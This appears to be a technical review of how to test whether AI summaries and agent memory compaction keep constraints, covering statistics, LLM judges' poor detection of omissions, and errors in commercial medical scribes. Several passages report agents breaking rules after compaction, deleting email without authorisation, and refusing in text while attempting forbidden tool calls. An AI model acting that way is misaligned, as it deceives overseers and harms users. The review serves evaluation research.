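The choice of baseline could also contribute. The model reads 100,000 tokens before answering the baseline questions but only a few hundred before answering the compacted ones, and this difference in length alone might change its answers. A better baseline would be the summary of a history that never contained the rule. Wang and colleagues already produce such summaries for the upper bound, so they would only need to ask the question without adding the rule.

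The low ER is also only partly due to compaction. With the rule in the full history, compliance was only 59.2%. Using that figure in the formula instead of the compacted one gives 8.0 / 43.2, or about 19%, so the rule's effect in these chats was already fairly weak before compaction reduced it to almost nothing.

The tester should measure the baseline rather than assume it is 50%. In the agent histories, the measured baseline was 46.1%, which gave an average ER of about 16%. Assuming a baseline of 50% would have given an average ER of 9%.

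### How many runs does a test need?

Each of Chen's seven models had 27 runs with the rule visible in the full history, and none of them broke it. This doesn't establish a violation rate of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of 27 runs without a violation is (1 − p)^27. Setting this chance to 5% gives a conventional upper limit for p:

(1 − p)^27 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/27) ≈ 10.5%.

The usual shortcut is the rule of three, which puts the limit at 3/n for n runs without a violation. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For the 27 runs here, the limit is about 11%. An agent that violates the constraint in one run out of ten would still complete 27 runs without a violation about 6% of the time.

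*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to safety tests in general. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% at this standard takes 299 clean runs, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. Even 0.1% could be too high for a rule that protects patients.

A well-chosen temptation reduces the number of runs needed to tell whether a summary kept the rule. In one of Kaur's examples, a procedure produces harm 90% of the time if the model is unsafe and 10% if it is safe. If agents that have lost the rule likewise break it 90% of the time, and agents that still have it break it 10% of the time, a single compliant run multiplies the odds that the rule survived by nine. If both kinds of agent would break the rule 90% of the time, a compliant run would not be evidence of whether it survived.

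These calculations assume that the runs are independent, but Chen's 27 runs are nine tasks repeated three times. If all three repeats of a task always turned out the same way, there would be only nine independent results, and the upper limit would be 28%. The right figure for new tasks is probably between 10.5% and 28%. The unit of counting also matters in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), where an AI evaluation system produced no false alarms on 20 components, which puts the upper limit at 13.9%. Dividing the same results into 54 smaller units would lower it to 5.4%, but the paper bases its safety claim on the 20 components.

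Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment has a similar problem. They report no unauthorised deletions before compaction in 100 sessions, but those sessions are 20 histories, each continued with five different phrases after compaction. The five versions of each history are identical up to the compaction, so the result is zero out of 20. This again gives a limit of 13.9%, not the 3% that 100 separate sessions would support.

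### Repeats and pairs

Repeating each case is still useful, because a single run can't show whether the agent breaks the rule always or one time in ten. But the gains shrink quickly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of an average score as

variance = (variance between cases + variance within a case / K) / n

where n is the number of cases and K is the number of runs of each. In Miller's example, running each case twice cuts the variance by a third and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Adding new cases keeps helping.

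Counting repeats as new cases makes a result look more precise than it is. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for similarity between results in the same group. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. Another method repeatedly draws whole groups at random and measures how much the result changes. *evalci* (2026), a software library, does this for repeated answers to the same question, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does it for paraphrases. In the drug test, ten rewordings of the ban on drug X should count as one group.

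Miller also advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, just to reduce noise. At temperature zero a model nearly always gives its most likely answer, so an agent that breaks a rule in 40% of ordinary runs might never break it in the test. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* ran its trials at zero, so its rates may not match those of systems run at higher temperatures.

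A test is more precise when every condition uses the same cases, because an agent is more likely to break the rule in some histories than in others. Suppose a tester runs an agent on 40 histories before and after summarising them. The agent breaks the rule both times in 6 of them, only after summarising in 10, only before in 2, and never in 22. McNemar's test uses only the 12 histories where the outcome changed. If summarising made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur about 4% of the time. A tester who ignored the pairing would compare 8 violations in 40 with 16 in 40 and get about 9% instead, which would make the evidence look weaker than it is.

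### Injected and natural constraints

Apart from the inbox results, all of Wang and colleagues' figures so far come from injected constraints, which a tester writes and inserts into existing material. Injection lets the tester use the same history without the constraint as a baseline, and move or reword the constraint while keeping everything else the same.

Inserting a rule into a finished transcript doesn't change the replies that follow it. One of the 15 rules is "Reply in bullet points only, no paragraphs." If this rule is inserted into a chat's first message, hundreds of later replies may ignore it without any complaint from the user. A summariser could reasonably treat the rule as no longer applying. This may partly explain why compliance was poor even without compaction, and it could make tests with injected rules overstate the loss. The chats are also unusual because each joins about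 128 separate conversations on related topics.

Natural constraints avoid this because they were in the material from the start. Wang and colleagues collected 126 of them from GitHub issues, where people report software faults and request changes, along with the records of coding agents that worked on those issues. These constraints have no baseline, because the agent worked with the rule in view and sometimes repeated it, so deleting the original sentence doesn't recreate the history that would have existed without it. With one compaction method, the judge found only 0.8% of these rules in the compacted text, yet compliance was 80.2%. Without a baseline, we can't tell how much of that compliance was due to the rules.

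Natural collections also have biases. Wang and colleagues found candidates by searching for certain phrases, and 89 of the 126 rules came from paragraphs containing words such as "don't", "must not" or "never". The search would probably miss a rule such as "work only in the test folder".

Salle and colleagues used a language model to extract 269 constraints from 44 coding sessions with real users, and measured whether the next summary kept them. Using real sessions brings the test closer to ordinary use, but it doesn't show what the losses led to. In their program-rebuilding task, agents began breaking the benchmark's own rules before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't explain why they started.

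Injected rules are therefore better for finding out whether a transformation causes violations, and natural rules for checking how often real ones disappear.

### Multiple-choice questions and real tool calls

A multiple-choice question is easy to score, but it shows the model the compliant answer. Under one of Wang and colleagues' rules, the assistant must draft emails and never send them. The test request is to let Sarah know that the user will be late, and the model chooses between drafting the email and sending it. A model that has lost the rule might still choose the draft because it looks like the cautious option.

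For six of the rules, the model also had tools such as "send email" and could respond freely. The table shows compliance, except in the last row.

| | Multiple choice | Free response with tools |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint, full history | 43.3% | 27.8% |
| Constraint in full history | 66.0% | 73.4% |
| After compaction | 49.3% | 31.8% |
| Constraint restored | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Effective retention | 11.2% | 5.5% |

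Without the rule, the model complied much less often when it could not see the compliant option. Both columns lead to the same overall conclusion, which gives some support for using the cheaper method. But the free responses were harder to score, and the 5.5% excludes those the judge couldn't classify. Depending on how one counts them, effective retention could be anywhere from −9.4% to 8.5%.

A model's text can also differ from its actions. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six leading models and found that they sometimes refused a harmful request in text while attempting the forbidden tool call anyway. This happened in 219 cases even when the instructions stressed safety. A tester who read only the text would have counted those cases as compliant, so when a system can act, the tester should score its actions.

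Testers also have to decide whether a blocked attempt counts as a violation. Chen's program reads the tool call and records a violation if, for example, the recipient is outside the company, even though the benchmark never sends anything. *The Missing Boundary* counts a violation only if the action changes something in the simulated environment, so an attempt that a safeguard stops does not count. Chen's rule is better for testing whether a constraint survived, because an agent that tries to send a forbidden email is not following the constraint. The effect matters more for judging whether a whole system is safe to use.

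## How well can judges detect a lost constraint?

A judge, a language model that decides whether a constraint was preserved or obeyed, is usually good at noticing false statements but poor at noticing omissions. It does much better when the tester tells it which constraint to look for. Testers can always do this if they planted the constraint themselves, but a hospital checking a new summary often can't, because nobody has listed what the summary should contain.

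### What each instrument can see

Judges are only one way of checking.

| Instrument | Detects well | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | A drug name or number that has disappeared | Reversed or weakened rules that keep the keywords |
| Entailment model | Statements that the source doesn't support | Missing rules, unless the tester supplies the rule |
| Open-ended judge | Added or altered statements | Most omissions |
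| Closed check of one fact | Whether a named constraint is present | Anything not on the list |
| Inspection of actions | A forbidden action | A lost rule that the task never put to the test |
| Human review | Omissions and false statements, at moderate rates | Half or more of the omissions in two studies |

Keyword matching passes reversed rules, and it also reports a loss if the summary calls metformin by a brand name. Converting both texts to a standard form, with one name per drug and one way of writing each limit, removes some of these false alarms but doesn't catch the reversals. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) used a keyword score to measure how well safety rules survived compaction, and two people then labelled a sample of 100 results. The human labels showed a wider gap than the keyword score did.

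An entailment model estimates whether one text implies another, so the order of the two texts matters. Faithfulness checkers usually test whether the source implies each sentence of the summary, so they miss omissions. If the tester instead checks whether the summary implies the constraint, the same model can detect that the constraint is missing.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* proposes a test that edits the source. For example, the tester changes a guideline's limit for drug X from 30 to 45, then measures the probability a model assigns to the same summary given each version. If the summary states the limit of 30, its probability should drop sharply with the edited version. If it omits the limit, its probability should hardly change. The tester still has to specify which fact to check, and needs access to the model's token probabilities.

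Checking a model's actions doesn't require a judge, since a program can compare a tool call with the rule and get an exact answer. Rules about meaning, such as "don't promise a refund", are harder to check this way.

### Finding an omission that nobody has named

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and code changes. The best model averaged 71.2% on F1, a score that combines the share of missing lines it found with the share of its answers that were correct. Three models also had to find inserted lines, and scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. Their scores were 56.9% lower on average for omissions.

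The models date from early 2025, and an ordinary file-comparison program would find every missing line. The lasting result is that models are worse at detecting omissions than insertions. They also did worse when fewer lines were missing, so a single lost rule may be especially hard to detect. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model's attention mechanism, which works by looking up other parts of the text, has nothing to look up where there is a gap. Putting a placeholder in each gap raised scores by 35.7%, which supports this explanation, but it isn't a practical fix because it requires already knowing what is missing.

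Line comparison is useless for a summary, which rewords everything. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues tested judges on clinical notes written from transcripts of consultations. They first needed notes with a known omission. Clinician-written notes from public collections would not do as an answer key, because a model-based audit found at least one material discrepancy between every one of 98 such notes and its own transcript. So they built their own pairs:

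1. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and three further model calls checked the list.
2. Models repaired the clinician's note against the list, which gave a clean note.
3. Models made copies of the clean note with one error each. Some copies lacked a fact, and others had a fact added or altered.
4. For the newly built omissions, models from different families checked that the intended fact was gone and that the note still read naturally.

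As a check on step 1, the listing model recovered 646 of 650 facts that human authors had written down for the same consultations. Step 3 was difficult because almost a third of the facts appeared more than once in a note, and only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every mention of a fact passed the check. The finished set has 500 pairs, 298 with a missing fact and 202 with an added or altered one. The main evaluation used 495 of these pairs, along with 112 clean notes.

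The judge scored each note separately. Paired discrimination is the share of pairs in which the flawed note scored lower than its clean version, plus half the share that tied, so guessing gives 0.5. In one design, the note with the omission scored lower in 27% of pairs and tied in 63%, which gives 0.27 + 0.63/2 ≈ 0.585.

Fox and colleagues tried eight designs, varying whether the judge checked only accuracy or completeness too, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score out of ten, and whether they asked it once or eight times. Paired discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

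In ordinary use, the judge has to assess a single note without a complete version to compare it with. The best scoring design flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of those without one, a difference that could easily be chance. A yes-or-no design that asked about completeness flagged 42.3% and 32.1%, respectively.

All the added and altered notes came from an earlier version of the benchmark, so those errors were not built in quite the same way as the omissions. This probably doesn't explain the gap, because the best design also scored 0.83 on a separate set of errors that physicians had labelled, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a judge from another model family, showed a similar gap (0.96 against 0.68 on one design). Gemini did better on single notes, flagging 19.9% of those with omissions and 2.1% of the clean ones. So the finding that judges are useless on single notes applies to the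 main GPT-family model at its no-reasoning setting, but the weakness on omissions seems more general.

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, found much the same when judges assessed whether a medical chatbot's answers were complete. Clinicians would still have had to review more than 90% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones. Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they named the same main omission only 24.6% of the time. Measuring only how often their verdicts matched would not have revealed this disagreement.

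The choice of judge can also change the result. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters label the treatment advice in medical answers. Agreement between the models averaged a Cohen's kappa of 0.118, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The number of omissions reported also depended on the judge. These models were small, so larger judges may well agree more.

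### Which remedies failed, and what worked

In Fox and colleagues' tests, adding completeness to the judge's criteria raised detection of omissions, but it also raised false alarms. Replacing yes-or-no answers with scores lowered both. Asking the judge eight times instead of once raised paired discrimination by only about 0.04.

Changing the wording of a prompt helped a little more. The production checker whose prompt tells it not to flag missing information did no better when the researchers deleted that instruction. Adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6% but left false alarms at 12.1%, above the 10% that the researchers considered usable.

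They also tried GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt using a written account of the prompt's mistakes. One rewritten prompt gained 5.2 points of paired discrimination on the notes used to select it, but scored 2.3 points below the original on new notes.

An earlier GEPA run had produced a prompt that told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. It did poorly at first because the judge had no reasoning allowance and could write at most 1,024 tokens, which left little room for the list. With high reasoning effort and a limit of 12,000 tokens, paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.546 to 0.669, and the prompt became one of the two working detectors. Automatic prompt-writing may therefore have failed partly because the prompts were run under tight limits.

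The other detector does the same job in separate calls. One call lists the facts without access to the note. Another removes weak entries and grades how serious losing each remaining fact would be. The checker then checks whether each fact is in the note. The detector flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

Listing the facts helps because "does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" gives the judge something specific to search for, unlike "is anything missing?" Most of the gain, however, comes from asking for a separate verdict on each fact. An ordinary judge scored 0.570 on omissions. Giving it the list while still asking for one overall score raised this to 0.634, roughly 30% of the total gain, and asking for separate verdicts raised it to 0.786. Extra reasoning without a list raised the ordinary judge's score to 0.670, still below the score with separate verdicts.

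Averaging the verdicts loses much of this information. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. The difference is small because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same verdicts. A tester checking a summary that should contain ten constraints should report a result for each constraint instead of one overall percentage.

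The pipeline's advantage may come from its resemblance to the way its authors built the benchmark, since both start by listing facts from the transcript. But a cruder version with different prompts, and a different model listing the facts, reached 0.801 on the same pairs, so the advantage doesn't depend on those particular prompts. A physician who judged ten disagreements without knowing which system had given which verdict agreed with the pipeline on all ten, although the physician was one of the authors, who also sell evaluation tools.

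The quality of the list also matters. That cruder recipe extracted about 62 facts per consultation and flagged a note if any fact was not fully covered, so it flagged 98.7% of the clean notes. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh, 2026) instead learns from older summaries which sentences clinicians tend to include. In 25 hospital admissions, its detector found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one of two clinicians considered meaningful, compared with 3.3 for a full language-model pipeline. These counts don't show how many omissions the detector missed. A list learned from older summaries would also probably rank an important rule low if clinicians seldom write it down.

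### What does a flag mean?

Suppose one note in ten has an omission. If p is that share, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

chance that a flag is correct = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f).

For the pipeline, this is 0.1 × 0.246 / (0.1 × 0.246 + 0.9 × 0.027) ≈ 50%. The table applies the same calculation to both detectors for 1,000 notes, 100 of which have an omission.

| | Pipeline of separate calls | Single prompt with reasoning |
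|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Correct flags | 25 | 37 |
| False flags | 24 | 56 |
| Chance that a flag is correct | 50% | 40% |
| Chance that an unflagged note has an omission | 8% | 7% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

A flag from either detector is worth following up, because it raises the chance of an omission from 10% to 40% or 50%. The absence of a flag is very weak evidence that nothing was omitted. A flag from the best-scoring of the original eight designs would be correct about 12% of the time, hardly better than picking notes at random.

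The pipeline's flags are also easier to act on, because they identify the missing fact. The single prompt returns only a score below 10, so someone has to reread the note to find out why.

The 50% estimate is uncertain because the false-alarm rate comes from 3 flags among 112 clean notes. The 95% interval for that rate is 0.9% to 7.6%, so the chance that a flag is correct could range from 75% down to 26%.

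How often the pipeline's verdicts are correct also depends on how common omissions are. In Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, the summary had lost the rule in 75 of 100 sessions. If the pipeline had the same error rates there, 96% of its flags would be correct, but 70% of the summaries it passed would still lack the rule.

Neither detector's threshold carried over to real notes. Fox and colleagues ran both detectors on 261 notes from three commercial products, collected for a separate census. Detection rose to 51.7% for the pipeline and 85.1% for the single prompt, but false alarms rose to 22.4% and 44.2%. If one note in ten were affected, only about a fifth of the flags would be correct. The true share is probably higher, because notes counted as clean if an earlier review had found nothing wrong, and some of them surely had omissions. After the researchers reset the single prompt's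 threshold on these notes, its detection rate was 32.2%, with 5.2% false alarms. Anyone using such a detector would need to set the threshold on their own material.

### When the fact survives somewhere else

Both detectors fail when the main statement of a fact is gone but the fact still appears elsewhere in the note. For example, the allergy section might no longer list clindamycin while the plan still includes an instruction to avoid it because of the allergy. The evaluation set has 57 such notes. The pipeline flagged none of them and the single prompt flagged four, or 7%, about the same as its rate on clean notes.

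Strictly speaking, these notes omit nothing, so a judge that passes them is arguably right. Excluding these notes raises detection to 30.5% for the pipeline and 44.1% for the single prompt. But in 55 of the 61 cases across the whole benchmark, the surviving statement was under a different heading, where a doctor who consults only the allergy section would miss it.

The same could happen to a constraint. A summary might mention the ban on drug X under "background" but omit it from the dosing table that nurses use. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but they haven't tested this. A survival test would show whether the constraint's location matters.

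### Checking a constraint named in advance

Survival tests usually involve an easier task, because the tester knows the rule and only has to check whether the output preserves it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. They gave models short lists of words and a simple criterion, such as containing a double letter, and had them either judge one word at a time or list every word that qualified. In one family of models, F1 rose with model size from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing.

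Models showed the same weakness when reviewing someone else's list. After false alarms were subtracted, they detected 30% of the wrongly added items and 9% of the wrongly omitted ones, and the 9% was not clearly above zero. To be sure that nothing is missing, a reviewer has to produce the full list, which is the harder task. These results come from models that answered without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 could reason first, the gap between judging words and listing them almost disappeared, so newer judges that can reason may have less trouble with simple rules.

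Judges checking for a named constraint have agreed well with people. Wang and colleagues had a person check 50 summaries, half of which their judge had marked as keeping the constraint. The person couldn't see the judge's verdicts and agreed with all 50. But with only 25 verdicts of each kind, the error rate for either kind could still be as high as about 11%. This matters when very few summaries keep the constraint. If the judge found it in 1% of summaries, the true figure could be several times higher.

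Agreement is lower when the constraints come from real sessions and the summary may only imply them. Salle and colleagues had two strong models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, check the same 269 constraints. They agreed on 88.8%, but most constraints had survived, so chance alone would produce agreement about two times in three. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.681. GPT marked 22 constraints as dropped that Claude considered preserved, and the reverse happened 8 times. These counts imply a drop rate of 19% with Claude as the judge and 24% with GPT. A five-point difference between two systems could therefore disappear, or reverse, if each had a different judge.

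A closed check can also be too narrow. The pipeline's coverage score did worse than all eight ordinary designs at separating notes with added or altered content from clean ones (0.66), because a note can contain a false statement without omitting a true one. The tester therefore needs a separate check for contradictions.

### Scoring outputs singly or side by side

Many evaluations have a judge mark each output for quality instead of checking individual facts. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) show in *One Token Away from Collapse* how much this can miss. They asked models 40 questions with and without a trivial restriction, such as a ban on commas. The restrictions made the answers much less thorough. They seemed to reduce the quality of Llama-3.1-8B's answers by 3.5% when GPT-4o-mini marked the answers one at a time, but by 23.4% when it marked the restricted and unrestricted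 answers together. For a ban on bullet points, the drops were zero and 12.9% respectively.

Each restricted answer was coherent and accurate by itself, so what it lacked became apparent only when the judge compared it with the other answer. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the single marks combined four qualities while the side-by-side figure covered only comprehensiveness. Two other checks also found a loss. Across three models, the restricted answers contained only 49.8% of the individual claims checked. Ten human raters, who compared the answers without knowing which was which, put the drop in comprehensiveness for Llama at 27.0%.

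A side-by-side comparison might not reveal a single lost constraint. These answers had lost about half their claims, whereas Fu and colleagues' models could see the complete text beside the shortened one and still missed individual lines. (In Fox and colleagues' paired tests, the judge saw only one note at a time, and the researchers compared the scores afterwards.) Two summaries being compared may also both lack the same rule, so at least one of the texts should be known to contain it.

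### How much does a person have to reread?

People miss omissions too, but omissions don't seem to be especially hard for them to spot. Biro and colleagues (2025), whom Fox and colleagues cite, planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The reviewing physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors. Having the source available probably helps. In a small study by Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, clinicians who had the source beside the summary found 50.4% of the omissions.

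CARE directs a clinician's attention by flagging summary sentences that the source may not support and, separately, source sentences that seem important and are missing from the summary. GPT-5 first labels a set of example documents, using a human-written summary as a guide to what is important. A cheaper model then scores every sentence for importance and coverage, and CARE chooses thresholds that keep missed errors within a limit, set at 15% in the main experiments.

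The two flags have different guarantees:

- For unsupported statements, on average no more than 15% of documents should contain one that has no flag.
- For omissions, the average share of a document's omissions that CARE fails to show the clinician should be at most 15%, with 95% confidence in the calibration.

Both are averages over many documents like those used for calibration, so neither guarantees the result for a particular summary. If a document has ten omissions and CARE shows nine, that counts as a loss of only 10%. In the sets of long documents, 56% to 94% of documents had at least one omission that CARE did not show. The guarantee also depends on what GPT-5 labels as an omission. For doctor–patient conversations, the share missed was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by another's.

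The amount of rereading depends heavily on the type of document.

| Source | Average length in sentences | Sentences to reread | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray findings | 8 | 2 | 26% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 52 | 15 | 29% |
| Hospital stays | 115 | 71 | 62% |
| Records for discharge summaries | 359 | 236 | 66% |
| Biomedical articles | 169 | 122 | 72% |

A clinician can reasonably be asked to reread 15 sentences, but rereading 236 would save little over reading the whole record. Using an entailment model to score coverage increased the rereading, raising the share for conversations from 29% to 57%, and an embedding-based score raised it to 65%. The language-model judge may have had an unfair advantage, since it came from the same family as the model that wrote the labels.

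With CARE's help, coverage of omissions in the clinician study rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, and reviews took no longer. But the 79.0% includes every omission that CARE displayed, even if the clinician did not act on it. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose to 60.3%, but with three readers and 75 reviews, that rise could be due to chance. In an automated check, omissions fell by similar amounts in both groups' edited summaries.

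CARE also gives all omissions equal weight. The 15% it may miss could include a contraindication as easily as a detail of the patient's history, so a constraint that must not be lost still needs a check that looks for it specifically.

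## What do summaries of medical and scientific texts lose?

Model-written notes of medical consultations sometimes lose or distort allergies, doses and follow-up instructions, and summaries of research often drop the limits on a finding. The frequency is hard to estimate because reviewers can find faults in just over a quarter of a set of notes or in nearly all of them, depending on how strict they are. The main studies don't count contraindications separately, so the closest evidence concerns allergies and medicines. An allergy is a fact about a patient, but it implies a constraint, since nobody should prescribe penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it.

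### Errors in three commercial scribes

An ambient scribe is a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. The researchers wrote 40 of the consultations and took the rest from two public collections, one from the UK and one from the US. None involved real patients.

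A model searched every note eleven times for specific kinds of error and once for any other error. Two models from different families then tried to refute each of the 5,898 candidate errors that the first model had rated important enough to check, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one.

The largest group has 111 findings about allergies and medicines, from 33 consultations. Different searches often found the same error, and the researchers estimate that the group contains about 47 distinct errors. The table gives examples from this and other groups, and its last column treats each statement as a constraint.

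| In the consultation | In the note | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| The patient answers a question about allergies | A new prescription, but no allergy status | Omission |
| The patient should stay off work until the problem is sorted out | A plan that doesn't mention work | Omission |
| Sudden weight gain is a reason to get in touch urgently | Weight gain appears with the routine booking instruction | Weakening |
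| The doctor offers a choice of two antibiotics | Prescriptions for both | Contradiction |
| Up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets, four times a day | 500 mg up to four times a day | Contradiction (the limit is too strict) |
| The answer about allergies is inaudible | An aspirin allergy | Invented constraint |

The last two errors make the rules stricter, which isn't necessarily safe. The patient with the invented allergy had chest pain, and a doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

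The antibiotics example is among 46 findings in which the note recorded a plan or an option as already done. Under the researchers' grading scheme, 44 of these were in the most serious category, for errors that would plausibly change treatment or affect safety. If a note says a heart tracing has been done when nobody has booked it, the patient may never get one.

In one consultation, the doctor suggested a thumb splint, immediately withdrew the suggestion and chose a wrist brace. Notes from two of the products recorded the thumb splint as applied. An expired exception can become permanent in the same way.

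The scribes had no access to patient records, though some clinics would give them access. A record might have supplied the correct names, sexes and dates, and excluding the invented ones lowers the failure rate to 24.8%. A record might also list an allergy that the note omits, unless the patient was mentioning it for the first time.

### How strict should the reviewer be?

The 31.3% figure comes from reviewer models instructed to reject any finding they could defensibly reject. Fox and colleagues compared this standard with others on about a fifth of the notes.

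| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Reject if at all defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Reject if at all defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same model, given the same evidence, upheld more than eight times as many candidates when its instruction changed. Clinicians may be closer to the lenient standard. Two clinicians checked separate samples without knowing which candidates the panel had upheld. One agreed with 20 of 21 published findings and the other with 12 of 12, but between them they also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be real errors. Because they accepted almost everything, it is unclear whether they would have rejected a false finding.

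Strict review removes a larger share of suspected omissions than of suspected inventions. The panel upheld 24.6% of the candidates from the search for fabricated content, but only 6.1% of those from the search for omissions. Anyone can check whether a statement is in the transcript, but deciding what a note should have included takes judgement. This helps to explain why omissions made up 23.1% of the findings here, compared with 54% to 86% of the errors in three earlier audits by human reviewers. The panel also tended to reject an omission if the fact appeared anywhere else in the note, which was the reason for a quarter of the 40 rejections the researchers examined.

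The results are closer when counted by note instead of by error. In the census, 15.4% of notes had at least one omission. In a pilot by Taylor and colleagues (2026), which Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing their own AI drafts reported omissions in 18% of them.

### Counting sentences instead of notes

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports error rates that look far lower. The researchers ran 18 experiments, mostly with GPT-4, each generating 25 notes from transcripts of primary-care consultations. Two doctors checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 1.47% had no support in the transcript. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the doctors marked 3.45% as relevant but missing from the note. All the researchers worked for Tortus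 AI, and the experiments started from its product's prompts.

The notes averaged 29 sentences. If unsupported sentences occurred at random, the share of notes with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^29 ≈ 35%.

The true share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same notes. Even so, "1.47% of sentences" and "one note in three" could describe notes of similar quality. Both studies used the same UK collection of recorded consultations, and in the scribe census, 43.4% of the notes from that collection had some kind of failure.

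The omission rate is harder to interpret, because the 49,590 sentences include greetings and small talk that no note should keep. The share of relevant sentences missing from the notes must therefore be higher than 3.45%.

The doctors called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. They rated 44% of the unsupported sentences and 16.7% of the omissions as major, and Asgari and colleagues conclude that unsupported statements are more likely to cause harm. That is true of a single error, but omissions were nine times as common, so the notes had more major omissions (286, or about 0.64 per note) than major unsupported sentences (84, or about 0.19 per note).

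About 35% of the major omissions (roughly 100 sentences) concerned the patient's background, which covers medical history, medicines, allergies, and family and social circumstances. Another 10% (roughly 29 sentences) concerned explanations and plans, which would include follow-up instructions. The paper doesn't give a separate count for allergies.

The totals also combine prompts of very different quality. One revised prompt told the model always to record whether the patient had drug allergies, to include important negatives such as "no fever", and to preserve quantities. It produced 10 major omissions in 25 notes, compared with 24 for an earlier prompt. Another series of revisions reduced major omissions from 61 to zero. By the calculation used for clean test runs, finding none in 25 notes is compatible with major omissions in up to 11% of notes. The researchers also refined and compared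 the prompts on the same transcripts, so the best prompt might do worse on new consultations.

GPT-4 made 47 major omissions when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then wrote the note from that list, compared with 24 for a prompt without this step. Listing facts helps a judge find omissions, but here it gave GPT-4 an extra chance to make them, since a fact missing from the list might never reach the note.

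### Incomplete answer keys and unstable severity grades

Many evaluations compare a model's note with a clinician's, but clinicians' notes are poor references. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* audited such notes against the transcripts and found an average of 10.7 material discrepancies per note in the UK collection and 7.1 in the US one. Missing facts made up 56% of the UK discrepancies. If the clinician's note omits an allergy, a model that also omits it is not penalised, while a model that records it may be. The transcript is a safer reference, although it contains more than a good note needs.

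Severity grades can vary just as much. When two leading models graded the importance of the same details without written criteria, their agreement was barely better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.18). Another pair of models, given written criteria, reached 0.66. The second pair graded a different set of details, so the criteria may not explain the whole difference. Still, a count of "critical" errors means little unless the criteria are published with it.

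These choices probably explain much of the disagreement in the wider literature. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies, whose reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Only one of the 30 analysed the risks to patient safety.

### Do clinicians leave out less?

In one experiment, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write the notes. These had slightly more unsupported statements than the GPT-4 notes but fewer omissions. The researchers also say that notes from their best prompts had fewer errors than human-written ones, citing an earlier study that found one error and four omissions per human-written note. But this compares only major errors in the GPT-4 notes with errors of every severity in the human ones. When minor omissions are included, notes from the best prompt left out about 2.2 items each. This is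 still below four, but different reviewers counted the omissions in each study.

Other comparisons mostly favour people. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* compares notes used to pass a patient from the emergency department to another team. Physicians' notes scored 4.16 out of 5 for completeness and 4.50 for patient safety, while the model's scored 4.00 and 4.06. Fox and colleagues' census had no human comparison, but they cite two studies of AI scribes that did. Palm and colleagues (2025), who were researchers at a scribe vendor, report that reviewers found unsupported content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes. In the study by Reddy and colleagues (2026), notes from eleven products scored below those of 18 human note-takers on every measure of quality.

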